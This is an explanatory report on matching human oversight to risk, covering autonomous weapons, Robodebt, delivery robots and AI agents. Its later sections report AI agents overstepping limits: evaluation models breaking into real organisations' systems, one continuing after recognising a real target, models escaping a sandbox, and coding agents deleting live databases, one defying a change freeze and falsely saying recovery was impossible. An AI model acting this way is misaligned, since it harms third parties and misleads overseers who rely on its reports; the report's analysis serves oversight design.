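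The revision also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg did not link the strike to AI, and the strike is evidence about AI targeting only if the investigation finds a link.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic supplied AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. The company held that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. In January 2026 the Pentagon required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon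 took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it in February and March.

The president's June memorandum made the policy general by ordering the termination of contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. By the start of October, an appeals court had upheld the department's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

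Both sides have a reasonable case. An elected government has a better claim than a supplier to decide how its forces fight, and a commander may not want to lose a tool in battle because of a company's terms of service. But the supplier may know more about how its model fails, and whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical question that winning a contract dispute doesn't answer.

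Britain has been more restrictive. In 2022 its defence ministry said that it had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop any, and opposed weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, summarises the current British standard as "appropriate human oversight". Britain may now be reconsidering. The Financial Times reported that the country might allow AI to choose targets in war, according to a single line in a Russian news item, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. One line is too little to show what the government would permit or whether it has decided anything.

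### The arguments for meaningful human control

Critics of the American wording prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a treaty that would require such control whenever a weapon uses force and ban weapons that operate without it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should adopt it too.

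In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more exactly, by setting two conditions. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who use it, for instance by holding fire when their reasons for attacking no longer apply. It must also be possible to trace its actions to at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects. An officer who approves named targets he can't evaluate would satisfy neither condition very well, while a carefully planned automatic defence might satisfy both.

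The first argument for such control is that people prevent errors. Someone watching a strike can notice an ambulance that the planners didn't expect, and can show mercy or suspect a trick. Human Rights Watch argues that machines lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians. In practice, however, the Vincennes crew introduced an error, and the crew that shot down the Tornado failed to correct one. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment, but his title is a reminder that people also make this mistake without machines. The argument therefore supports control only where the person has time and information that the machine lacks.

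Accountability is a separate concern. If a weapon chooses a target that nobody foresaw, its commander may not have intended a crime, its programmer may have been careful, and the weapon can't be prosecuted. Human Rights Watch says this lack of accountability makes the law less able to deter future violations. Requiring human approval gives investigators someone to hold responsible, but it can be the wrong person. Blaming an officer for missing an error in a 20-second review would protect the people who set that pace. Elish described this danger as the moral crumple zone.

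The third argument is that killing a person by algorithm violates human dignity, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, because nobody has considered whether that person should die. Its defenders have to explain why a mine or an artillery shell fired at distant coordinates is different, since nobody considers the individual victims of those weapons either. They can answer that a person chose where to fire the shell, but then they are objecting to careless human decisions as much as to machines. The argument is strongest against weapons that identify people as targets, and it hardly applies to a Phalanx shooting at a missile.

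### Weapons without live oversight

Defenders of autonomous weapons first cite speed. A ship under missile attack may be lost if its defenses must wait for human approval. The argument also applies between rivals, since a force that waits may lose to one that doesn't. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that competitors' choices put pressure on the United States.

The speed argument is strong when the threat sets the deadline, but much weaker for a list of buildings to bomb next week. There the attacker controls the timetable, and a slower check mainly requires more staff. Speed can also undermine supervision. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that on-the-loop oversight collapses under realistic conditions because of automation bias and short decision times. The loss of the F/A-18 fits that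 claim, but the claim is too broad if it covers every supervised weapon, since Patriot crews also used automation to engage real missiles.

Jamming is a different reason to do without live oversight. Once an enemy cuts its radio link, a drone that needs an operator's approval is useless or falls back on a default chosen by its designer. If the drone abandons its attack, the enemy can defeat it with a cheap transmitter, but if it carries on, jamming can turn a weapon with a human in the loop into one that no human controls. The worst case is a weapon that selects new targets by itself after losing contact, which the 2012 version of the US directive ruled out for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms.

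A Russian drone strike in Ukraine shows what the second default could look like. On 6 July 2026 the drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India, citing an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that its software then selected a specific target, apparently the propane tanks. Investigators inferred this from a computer and software in the wreckage. A person had chosen to attack the station, so having someone approve the final aim point during the strike might not have saved anyone. But the same software could select a target that its operators never intended to hit.

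The philosopher Nathan Wood defends some weapons without live oversight against the charge that nobody would be responsible for them. In a 2023 paper on "responsibility gaps", he objects that critics treat very different autonomous weapons as a single class. A worry about a system that learns and behaves unpredictably need not apply to one that attacks a narrow type of target in a known way. A commander who launches a Harpy against military radars knows roughly what it will do, so she can be responsible for the result, as she is when she orders an artillery barrage. This argument works best for simple weapons and less well for software whose users can't predict its behaviour. It also addresses only who is responsible for an error, not how to prevent it.

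The Dutch government has accepted a related view. In 2015 two of its advisory bodies, on international affairs and on international law, argued that people can keep meaningful control in a "wider loop". They defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching predefined criteria after humans decide to deploy it, and that nobody can stop once the attack has started. People exercise control before launch, when they choose the objective, set the criteria, select the weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Armed forces already plan many attacks this way. A pilot who releases a bomb at given coordinates often relies on a judgment that others made hours earlier.

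Critics reply that the bomb's planners know the place it will hit, while the planners of an autonomous attack may know only the kind of target. Suppose they check an area at dawn and send a radar-hunting weapon to search it for six hours. During the search, the enemy parks a radar of the right type beside a hospital. The signal still matches, but the estimate of civilian harm is now wrong, and nobody can act on the change.

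Planners can reduce the risk that their knowledge goes out of date, without restoring live control, by limiting the duration and area of the weapon's search. The controls proposed by SIPRI and the Red Cross include both limits for this reason. In a twenty-minute search over open sea, planners' knowledge is unlikely to go out of date. Over a town, limits strict enough to give the same confidence might leave the weapon with few targets to find. An armed force that relied on the wider loop there would have to show how long its estimate of civilian harm stays valid, and end the search before then.

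## Environmental risk: how the setting changes the control needed

Environmental risk is the risk that comes from where a system acts. A weapon that seeks out radars, for example, poses less environmental risk over open sea than over a town. How severe or reversible the harm would be also depends on what the system can do, and needs a separate assessment.

### Six features of a setting

A designer can judge how risky a setting is by checking six features. The first is predictability, meaning how much people can know about the conditions beforehand and how long that knowledge will stay true. The second is who may be present, especially people who never agreed to be near the machine. The third is the speed of events, which limits how long anyone has to step in. The fourth is whether hostile people may try to fool, block or capture the system, since they will deliberately look for its weak points.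 The fifth is whether the overseer can see what is happening and get a command to the system. The sixth is how closely the setting matches the one in which developers tested the system, because their results may not apply in a different one.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) use a similar list for weapons in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The report rates a weapon's surroundings by predictability, observability, controllability and adversarial character. Controllability means how far users can shape the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out.

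These features can change within hours. A shopping street is nearly empty at six in the morning and crowded at noon. They can also change during a single task. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to its search area than during the search. A rating therefore has to cover the worst conditions the system may meet, unless something reliably stops the system when conditions get worse.

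### The conditions in which a car may drive itself

Makers of automated cars state the setting in advance and call it the operational design domain. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard for levels of driving automation, defines it as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". One example in the standard is a vehicle that may drive itself only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

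The levels run from 0 to 5 and describe what a person still has to do. At Level 3 the car drives, but someone must be ready to take over when the car signals. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, because the car can stop safely on its own. A Level 5 car would have no restricted domain and would have to handle any road conditions that a typically skilled driver could.

SAE International treats the level and the domain separately, and an accurate description of a Level 3 or 4 car must include both. Driverless airport shuttles reached Level 4 decades ago because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build, despite its lower number. A company that advertises "Level 4" without naming the domain omits much of what a buyer needs to judge the risk.

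According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers who have stated the conditions must also show that the vehicle is safe within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developers can't show this, they may have to narrow the conditions further.

Detection can be difficult because road conditions change quickly. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 car that needs visible lane lines reaches a stretch where they have faded. It can keep driving briefly by using a digital map or following the car ahead. When the lines are missing for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

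A digital map can keep a car inside a boundary, and sensors can detect heavy rain. But a company can't stop pedestrians from crossing a public road outside crosswalks, and the designers of the Uber software in Tempe had not allowed for people doing so. Writing "no pedestrians outside crosswalks" into the car's domain would have accurately described the software's limits without making the car safer.

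Regulators now rely on these descriptions too. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley. Manufacturers would also have to monitor cars in service and revise their list of hazards based on what they learned, which could help them find errors in the original description.

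### Rating the setting separately from the machine

A working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to measure settings more generally. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe an unmanned system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from people. They use the example of a washing machine to explain why all three are needed. Completing a cycle without human help doesn't make the machine highly autonomous, because its task and surroundings are so simple.

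Huang and colleagues propose measuring environmental complexity with a "solution ratio", the number of choices open to a robot divided by the number that would serve its task. If a robot can make twelve moves and three of them are acceptable, the ratio is 4. On a flat, empty field, every move is acceptable and the ratio is 1. If no move is acceptable, the complexity is infinite. The ratio does not always reflect how hard a move is to carry out, because a wide bridge and a narrow one may both score 1. They therefore add a difficulty rating, which runs from open ground to a gap too narrow for the robot.

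They also listed what makes surroundings complex, including terrain, weather, traffic, decoys, jamming and lost communications. But they left many of the scales undefined and admitted that the axes overlap. For example, a wall in a robot's path could count as part of its environment or part of its mission. They had not settled whether the same place is equally complex for a person and a machine.

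The solution ratio measures how difficult a place is for the robot, which is only part of environmental risk. A boulder field with nobody in it could score as more complex than a school playground. Huang and colleagues come closer to describing risk when they postulate, but don't test, that it grows with the gap between the ability a mission requires and the ability the system has. This explains why a street can be reasonably safe for one robot and dangerous for another.

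They also warn against always averaging scores. A system that plans well but perceives badly can't carry out a complex mission, so its overall score should be the lower of the two. The same caution applies to the six features, because a quiet, empty, well-mapped site could average out as low risk even if the overseer loses contact whenever the machine goes behind a building.

### Fences, time limits and supervisors

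An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger it, so the person who switches it on doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Boulanin and colleagues describe three kinds of control that can reduce this uncertainty or compensate for it:

- Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, its effects, and the area and time in which it operates. They also include fail-safe mechanisms, such as one that makes the weapon return or shut down if it leaves its area.
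- Controls on the environment keep people and objects out of danger through barriers, warnings and exclusion zones for ships or aircraft.
- Human supervision lets someone watch the weapon, veto an attack or switch it off.

Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need controls on the weapon, controls on its environment, and human supervision. When one of these is weak, the others must be stronger. For a weapon that attacks only objects, they accept that the first two could make live supervision unnecessary in some narrow circumstances. They don't think this is likely to work for weapons that attack people. A soldier may surrender at any moment and gain legal protection, and controls such as fences and timers can't respond to that change.

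Civilian machines allow the same kind of substitution. Imagine a large robotic mower in a field that a walker enters once every two hours on average, at unpredictable times. Over six hours that makes three walkers on average. If *m* is the average number who enter and nobody stops the mower for them, then

chance that at least one walker is at risk = 1 − e<sup>−m</sup>,

where e is about 2.718. The calculation assumes that walkers arrive independently, so it would not work for a school trip.

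| Arrangement | Average number at risk | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours, no fence or supervisor | 3 | 95% |
| Six hours, with a supervisor who stops the mower in time for 80% of walkers | 0.6 | 45% |
| Six hours, with a fence that keeps out 95% of walkers | 0.15 | 14% |
| Ten minutes, no fence or supervisor | 0.08 | 8% |
| Ten minutes, with the same fence | 0.004 | 0.4% |

With these invented numbers, a good fence protects more walkers than a fairly attentive supervisor does, and its protection doesn't fade as a supervisor's attention can. Running the mower for ten minutes with neither is safer still, but only if it can finish the job in that time. Splitting a six-hour job into 36 ten-minute runs exposes just as many walkers in total. Checking the field before each run helps, because a walker who has sat down in the long grass is then in danger for at most ten minutes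 instead of several hours.

A fence also has to last as long as the danger. A landmine can stay active for years after the army that laid it has left and the fence around it has fallen down. Since nobody can supervise a mine, armed forces have tried to protect civilians with warning signs and fences. Boulanin and colleagues note that these measures proved ineffective, and that a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

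### When judgment is most needed and hardest to supply

Speed, jamming and clutter all strengthen the case for human judgment, because they make a machine more likely to meet a situation its designers didn't foresee. They also make that judgment harder to exercise. Fast events leave the overseer less time to intervene. Jamming can cut off both her view and her commands. Clutter, meaning a scene full of similar or partly hidden objects, gives her more to examine in the same time.

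More overseers can help with clutter. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer.

A payload is equipment the vehicle carries, such as a camera. One drone with one camera would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. Fan-out estimates are far lower, at about one person for ten robots, but they concern how much work a fleet can do. Murphy and Burke were concerned with errors that go unnoticed when one person has to watch the vehicle, its equipment and its surroundings at once. Extra staff can't restore a jammed link, however, and Murphy and Burke also found that too many people make coordination inefficient.

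The three kinds of control can therefore fail together. If users can't predict, observe or control a place, Boulanin and colleagues put more weight on restricting the weapon and on human supervision. If an enemy may jam the link, users can't depend on supervision either, and have to restrict the weapon still further. Boulanin and colleagues also hold that users must have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects where they use it. So if the restrictions can't provide that certainty without supervision, users shouldn't send the weapon there.

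A person with a poor view of events may still know something the machine doesn't. A dispatcher who can't see a street clearly may know that a school there is about to let out. She can best use that knowledge before the robot sets out, by choosing another route. People can also gain time by slowing the machine down, though a ship's crew under missile attack can't do that.

### One delivery robot in two places

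A company might use a robot to carry parcels in a closed warehouse, then use the same model, with the same software, to deliver meals on a crowded street.

| Feature | Closed warehouse | Crowded street |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Level floor and marked routes | Roadworks, kerbs, rain and parked bicycles |
| People present | Trained staff | Children, dogs and people with poor sight |
| Speed of events | Forklifts keep to a low speed limit | A cyclist may appear within a second |
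| Hostility | Gates keep strangers out | Someone may block the robot or steal the food |
| Sight and reach | Ceiling cameras and reliable Wi-Fi | Blind corners and gaps in mobile coverage |
| Match with tests | The developers tested it in this building | They tested it in a quieter town |

Suppose the robot makes one potentially harmful error per 1,000 trips in the warehouse, and a remote overseer catches 90% of these errors, so 0.1 get through. On the street, it makes 20 errors per 1,000 trips, and poor visibility and lost signals reduce her catch rate to 50%, so ten get through. That is a hundredfold increase in uncaught errors from a twentyfold increase in the robot's errors, because the overseer also catches a smaller share of them.

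The overseer is still more useful on the street, where she prevents ten errors per 1,000 trips, compared with fewer than one in the warehouse. If the company has only one overseer, it should assign her to the street. It should also make her job easier by slowing the robot. At 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, the robot travels three metres during a two-second delay in the link. If halving its speed cut its errors to eight per 1,000 trips and let her catch 75% of them, she would miss only two.

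In the warehouse, the company could reasonably keep people over the loop. A manager would set the robot's routes and speed and review near misses, while bumpers would stop it on contact. On the pavement, an overseer could be on the loop. Before each road crossing, she could be in the loop, with the robot waiting at the kerb for her approval.

Stopping is a safe default at the kerb but not in the middle of the road, so if the link fails halfway across, the robot has to finish crossing or turn back by itself. If the warehouse holds a public open day, the company has to treat it as a different setting for the afternoon.

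### The surroundings of a software agent

The same features apply to AI agents that work only with software. A coding agent may delete records from a test copy of a database, which developers can restore, or from the live system, where customers lose their orders. An agent that reads only its company's own files has a more predictable setting than one that reads emails and web pages. Strangers can write either to mislead the agent, like the imaginary customer who told the refund agent that the manager had raised its limit. Internet access adds bystanders, because the agent may be able to reach organisations unrelated to its task.

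How well an overseer can control an agent depends on whether she can follow its actions as they happen and cut off its access at once. The agent's speed also matters, because it may act many times before anyone reads the log.

A change of setting is also easier to miss in software. Anyone can see that a robot has left the warehouse, but a configuration error can connect an agent to a live system while its instructions still describe a test.

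Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind. The company was using test environments from an outside firm, Irregular, to test whether its Claude models could break into the computers of made-up companies. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the internet available. In six test runs, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

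The models ran without the monitoring and misuse filters that Anthropic normally adds to its public products, because the company wanted to measure what the models could do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. A false belief about the setting had made it seem safe to leave out these controls.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations it was able to contact had not noticed anything. A sampled audit would probably have missed the problem too, because only about one run in 23,500 was affected, and a random sample of 3,000 would have had a 12% chance of including an affected run. Checking the environment itself would have been more effective. Anthropic says that testing every possible route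 to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The models were not a dependable safeguard. The oldest of the three recognised that it had reached a real system and continued. The second correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The company sees this as a hopeful sign but warns that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. It also judged its own case to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. That conclusion favours Anthropic as the models' developer, and the company said it was discussing an independent review with the AI evaluation organisation METR.

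According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A check for open connections before the test might have found nothing wrong. If a system can find new ways out, its overseers also have to monitor traffic leaving the test network during the test and be able to cut the connection.

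## System impact: how much harm the system can do

The setting influences how often a system makes errors and how many of them an overseer can catch. System impact is the harm done by the errors the overseer misses. A program that sends $40 refunds and an agent that manages a hospital's records may make errors equally often, but the hospital has far more reason to check the agent's work before it takes effect.

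### What makes a harm large

A harm is larger if it is severe, hard to reverse or spread over many people. It also matters who bears it and whether they can get redress (a correction or compensation). Even a refund program can cause harms that range from minor to severe, from easy to hard to reverse, and from affecting one person to affecting many.

| Dimension | Smaller harm | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|
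| Severity | A refund arrives a day late. | A customer can't pay her rent. |
| Reversibility | The shop can pay the missing $40 tomorrow. | The program has published her home address. |
| Number of people | The error affects one customer. | It affects every customer since January. |
| Who bears it | The shop, which chose the program | A customer who had no say in the choice |
| Redress | She phones a clerk, who corrects the error. | She gets no explanation and can't find anyone to ask. |

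The same software can have a very different impact in different jobs. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) gives the example of a program that scores students' writing slightly inaccurately. The errors hardly matter if students use the scores as feedback on ungraded homework. They matter more if the scores count towards school grades, and in a national exam they can keep a student out of university. Impact also depends on whether people can avoid the system. A chatbot can do more harm when it is the only way to reach an essential service than when customers can ask for a human clerk instead.

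Companies may overlook harm to other people. Tan and colleagues found that older methods for assessing software risk dealt mostly with threats to the organisation building the software. In one list of 64 risks, only two concerned the software's users. A shop that followed such a list would count a fraudulent refund as a loss, but it might not count an honest claim that the program wrongly refused, because the refusal saves the shop money.

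Rules such as Canada's and the EU's sort systems into overall levels, but a designer still needs to know which dimension makes the impact high, because different dimensions need different safeguards. For instance, a backup can make a harm reversible, but it doesn't give a customer anyone to complain to.

### Expected loss, one action at a time and in total

The simplest way to combine the size of a harm with its likelihood is to multiply them:

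expected loss = p × L,

where p is the probability that an action causes the harm and L is the loss if it does. If one refund in 100 goes to a fraudster and costs the shop $40, the expected loss is 40 cents per refund.

The estimated harm from one action can look negligible even when the total across all actions is not. Suppose the refund program sometimes underpays customers by $2 and, very rarely, sends a customer's bank details to a criminal.

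| Error | Probability per refund | Loss | Expected loss per refund | Expected loss per million refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpayment | 1 in 20 | $2 | 10 cents | $100,000 |
| Leaked bank details | 1 in 10 million | $50,000 | 0.5 cents | $5,000 |

The leak is 25,000 times as bad as one underpayment, but the underpayments in total cost twenty times as much as the leak. Few customers will complain about $2, so the shop may notice the underpayments only when it reviews many payments together.

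Expected loss also doesn't show whether errors come one at a time or all at once. For example, two programs might each send 10,000 refunds a day. The first gets one payment in 1,000 wrong at random, so it makes about ten errors a day and almost never more than 25. The second makes no errors except on one day in 1,000, on average, when a bad update makes every payment wrong. Both average ten errors a day over the long run. But if staff can correct 50 errors a day, they can keep up with the first program, while one bad day with the second leaves them 200 days of work.

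The two programs need different oversight. The overseer has to find scattered errors one by one, but she may need to recognise only one example of a shared fault, provided she can then stop the whole program.

### Where expected loss misleads

Averages are a poor guide when one loss can end a business, as one nearly did at Knight Capital in 45 minutes. A shop with $500,000 in the bank can budget for losing exactly $10,000 every year. A 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss, but the $1 million loss would bankrupt the shop, and there is about a 40% chance of it happening within 50 years. Profits from earlier years help only if the shop has saved enough of them to cover the loss, and a bankrupt shop can't earn the money back later.

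People disagree about how much money, if any, could represent a death or a false accusation of fraud, so an analyst who assigns a value to L for such harms is making a moral choice. Even purely financial harms can be hard to compare. A $200 loss is trivial to a large retailer and may be two weeks' food for one of its customers, but it has the same value in the formula.

Probabilities can also be guesses. Suppose a shop's coding agent has completed 500 database jobs without deleting anything important. If the jobs were alike and independent, the shop can be 95% confident only that the chance of such a deletion is below about 0.6% per job. If a deletion could lose the shop $1 million, the expected loss could be between almost nothing and $6,000 per job. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a million, the shop would need about three million jobs without such a deletion,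 and the result still would not apply to a new kind of job.

Expected loss is most useful for frequent, moderate losses that an organisation can measure and absorb. For rare disasters, the size of the loss, L, is often easier to estimate than its probability, p, so it makes sense to ask first what would happen if the error occurred.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one faulty calculation hundreds of thousands of times. The Department of Human Services piloted it in 2015 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It ran on fixed rules, and the Royal Commission into the scheme later called the automation extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

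The software compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the totals their employers had given the tax office. If someone didn't explain a difference, it spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had stated, often a whole year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would spread her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and count A$500 as earned in each, including those when she had truthfully reported nothing. It could then issue a demand that she repay some of her benefits, although Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

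The department had compared the same kinds of records for years, but it treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more detail. Robodebt removed most of this work so that it could cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Its planners wanted as little staff involvement as possible, because the promised savings depended on it.

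The department now expected recipients to do the checking. If they didn't respond, the software raised a debt, so in practice the person best placed to stop an error was the one it would harm. Recipients might have to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. They might also have moved house and never received the letter. The department had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letter to push people online. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistle-blower reported that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided.

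The department had evidence of the fault before it expanded the scheme. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. The commission concluded that, at full scale, about 60% of cases could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. In September 2016 the department went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, without properly evaluating the pilot. Its officers had once reviewed that many files in a year. By late January 2017, the software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

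About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Refunds could not reverse every harm. *Crude and cruel*, published by The Daily Aus, reports that the commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, and that its head was confident there had been other such tragedies.

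The errors were public knowledge by December 2016, but the government didn't announce an end to debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, and it promised refunds only in 2020. The delay had little to do with detecting the fault, since government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, and members of a tribunal later cancelled individual debts for the same reason. The department recalculated debts for the few people who won these appeals but went on using averaging for everyone else.

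Outside review failed partly because officials gave the reviewers false information. The department paused the online system in January 2017 but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that the system followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for a cabinet committee. The commission referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

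The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that agencies explain the process in plain language. It also called for agencies to publish their business rules for independent experts to examine, and for a public body with the power to audit such systems. An expert could have found the fault in the averaging rule by reading it, without examining individual debts.

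### A deleted database

In July 2025 a single action by an AI coding agent did a very different kind of damage. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from Replit. He said he had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable.

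Human approval would have been more likely to prevent harm here than in Robodebt, because a request to delete a live database is easy to recognise as dangerous. Lemkin had told the agent to ask first, but his instruction didn't technically prevent it from acting without approval. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes his complaint that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

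The damage turned out to be reversible. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried the rollback function and it worked. According to The Stack, Replit had already documented that a rollback covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. An overseer who needs to know whether she can undo an action should test the undo function herself, preferably before anything goes wrong.

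A similar deletion in April 2026 was much harder to repair. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, said that Cursor, an agent running on an Anthropic model, had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane explained that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the hosting company's software let one command erase the volume without confirmation. PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that some rental firms couldn't find the bookings of people who had arrived to collect cars.

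Both accounts come largely from the users who lost the data. But they suggest that the impact of a deletion depends less on the command than on where the backups are and whether the agent can reach them.

### A fixed threshold for approval

These deletions support a rule that some actions always need a person's approval, however unlikely an error seems. A company might apply it to any payment above $5,000 or any command that erases live data. The rule depends on the size of the possible loss, so nobody can avoid it by estimating a low p. It is also easy to audit, because an inspector only has to check whether someone approved the action, not reconstruct a risk calculation.

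The objection is that the rule guarantees a reviewer but not a useful one. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, so the expected loss is $10,000. A reviewer who catches 10% of the harmful cases, not far below the 13.6% in Anthropic's test of planted commands, reduces the expected loss to $9,000. But if the engineers test less carefully because they know someone will approve the action, and the chance of the loss before review rises to 1.2%, the expected loss after review is $10,800, which is more than it would have been without the reviewer.

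A threshold for single actions can also miss the harm of the whole system. If Robodebt had required an officer's approval only for debts above A$5,000, most of the wrong debts would probably have gone out unchecked. A threshold on total impact would have required approval for the scheme itself, but ministers did approve it in 2015. They relied on a proposal that didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

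The rule is still worth having for rare, severe and irreversible actions, where a pause does little harm and a person can understand what she is approving. But the company should have to show that its reviewers catch planted errors. If the reviewers can't, the company has to make the action less harmful or take away the system's permission to perform it.

### Making the harm smaller

A good backup can reduce the expected loss more than a good reviewer can. Suppose losing a database would cost $1 million, restoring it from a backup costs $5,000, and the backup works 99% of the time. The average cost of a deletion is then

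0.99 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $14,950.

If a reviewer stopped 90% of such deletions and there was no backup, the average loss would still be $100,000 for each deletion the agent attempted.

About two-thirds of the remaining $14,950 comes from the 1% of cases in which the backup fails. The company should therefore test its backups and store them where the agent can't delete them. It could then let the agent change ordinary records without approval but require a person's approval for any command that affects the backups.

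Preventing access to live data reduces the risk further. After Lemkin's loss, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. An agent that can reach only a test copy may still make the same mistake, but the mistake won't affect customers' data.

Staged release limits the harm from a shared fault. The operator starts with a small group, examines the results and expands only if they are good. If 60% of Robodebt's early results were wrong, an officer who checked 20 random cases against payslips would have had less than one chance in 10 million of finding no errors. Staging would have put her in the loop for the decision to expand, without requiring her to approve all 866,857 cases. The department released the scheme in stages but skipped the evaluation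 that should have come between them. Staging is less effective against rare faults, because a fault that affects one case in 100,000 would probably not appear among the first 1,000.

Undo functions give people more time to intervene. A storage service could hide deleted files at once but erase them only after 30 days. If the agent couldn't shorten the wait, an overseer would have 30 days to reverse the deletion instead of nine seconds to stop it. For welfare debts, the Royal Commission recommended that the agency hold off recovery, where the law allows, while a debt is under dispute or review. An error would then lead to a worrying letter instead of a deduction from someone's income, though the letter can do harm too.

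With reliable undo functions, people can often move from approving each action to watching the system or reviewing its results, provided someone checks before the time to undo runs out. If the program publishes a home address, the shop can take the page down, but strangers may already have read it, so any human check has to come before publication.

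## Published schemes that match human control to risk

Several governments and researchers have published schemes for deciding how much control people should have over a system. Some rate the possible harm, others list the uses that need oversight, and one would require strict human control of every weapon unless states agree on an exception. Most are based more on system impact than on environmental risk, so they can require the same level of human control for an agent on a closed network as for one on the open internet.

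### Singapore's matrix

The PDPC's 2020 framework classifies a decision by how likely it is to harm a person or organisation and how severe the harm would be. Rating each as high or low puts the decision in one of four cells. Each sector has to define harm for itself, since a wrong diagnosis in a hospital has little in common with a bad clothing recommendation in a shop.

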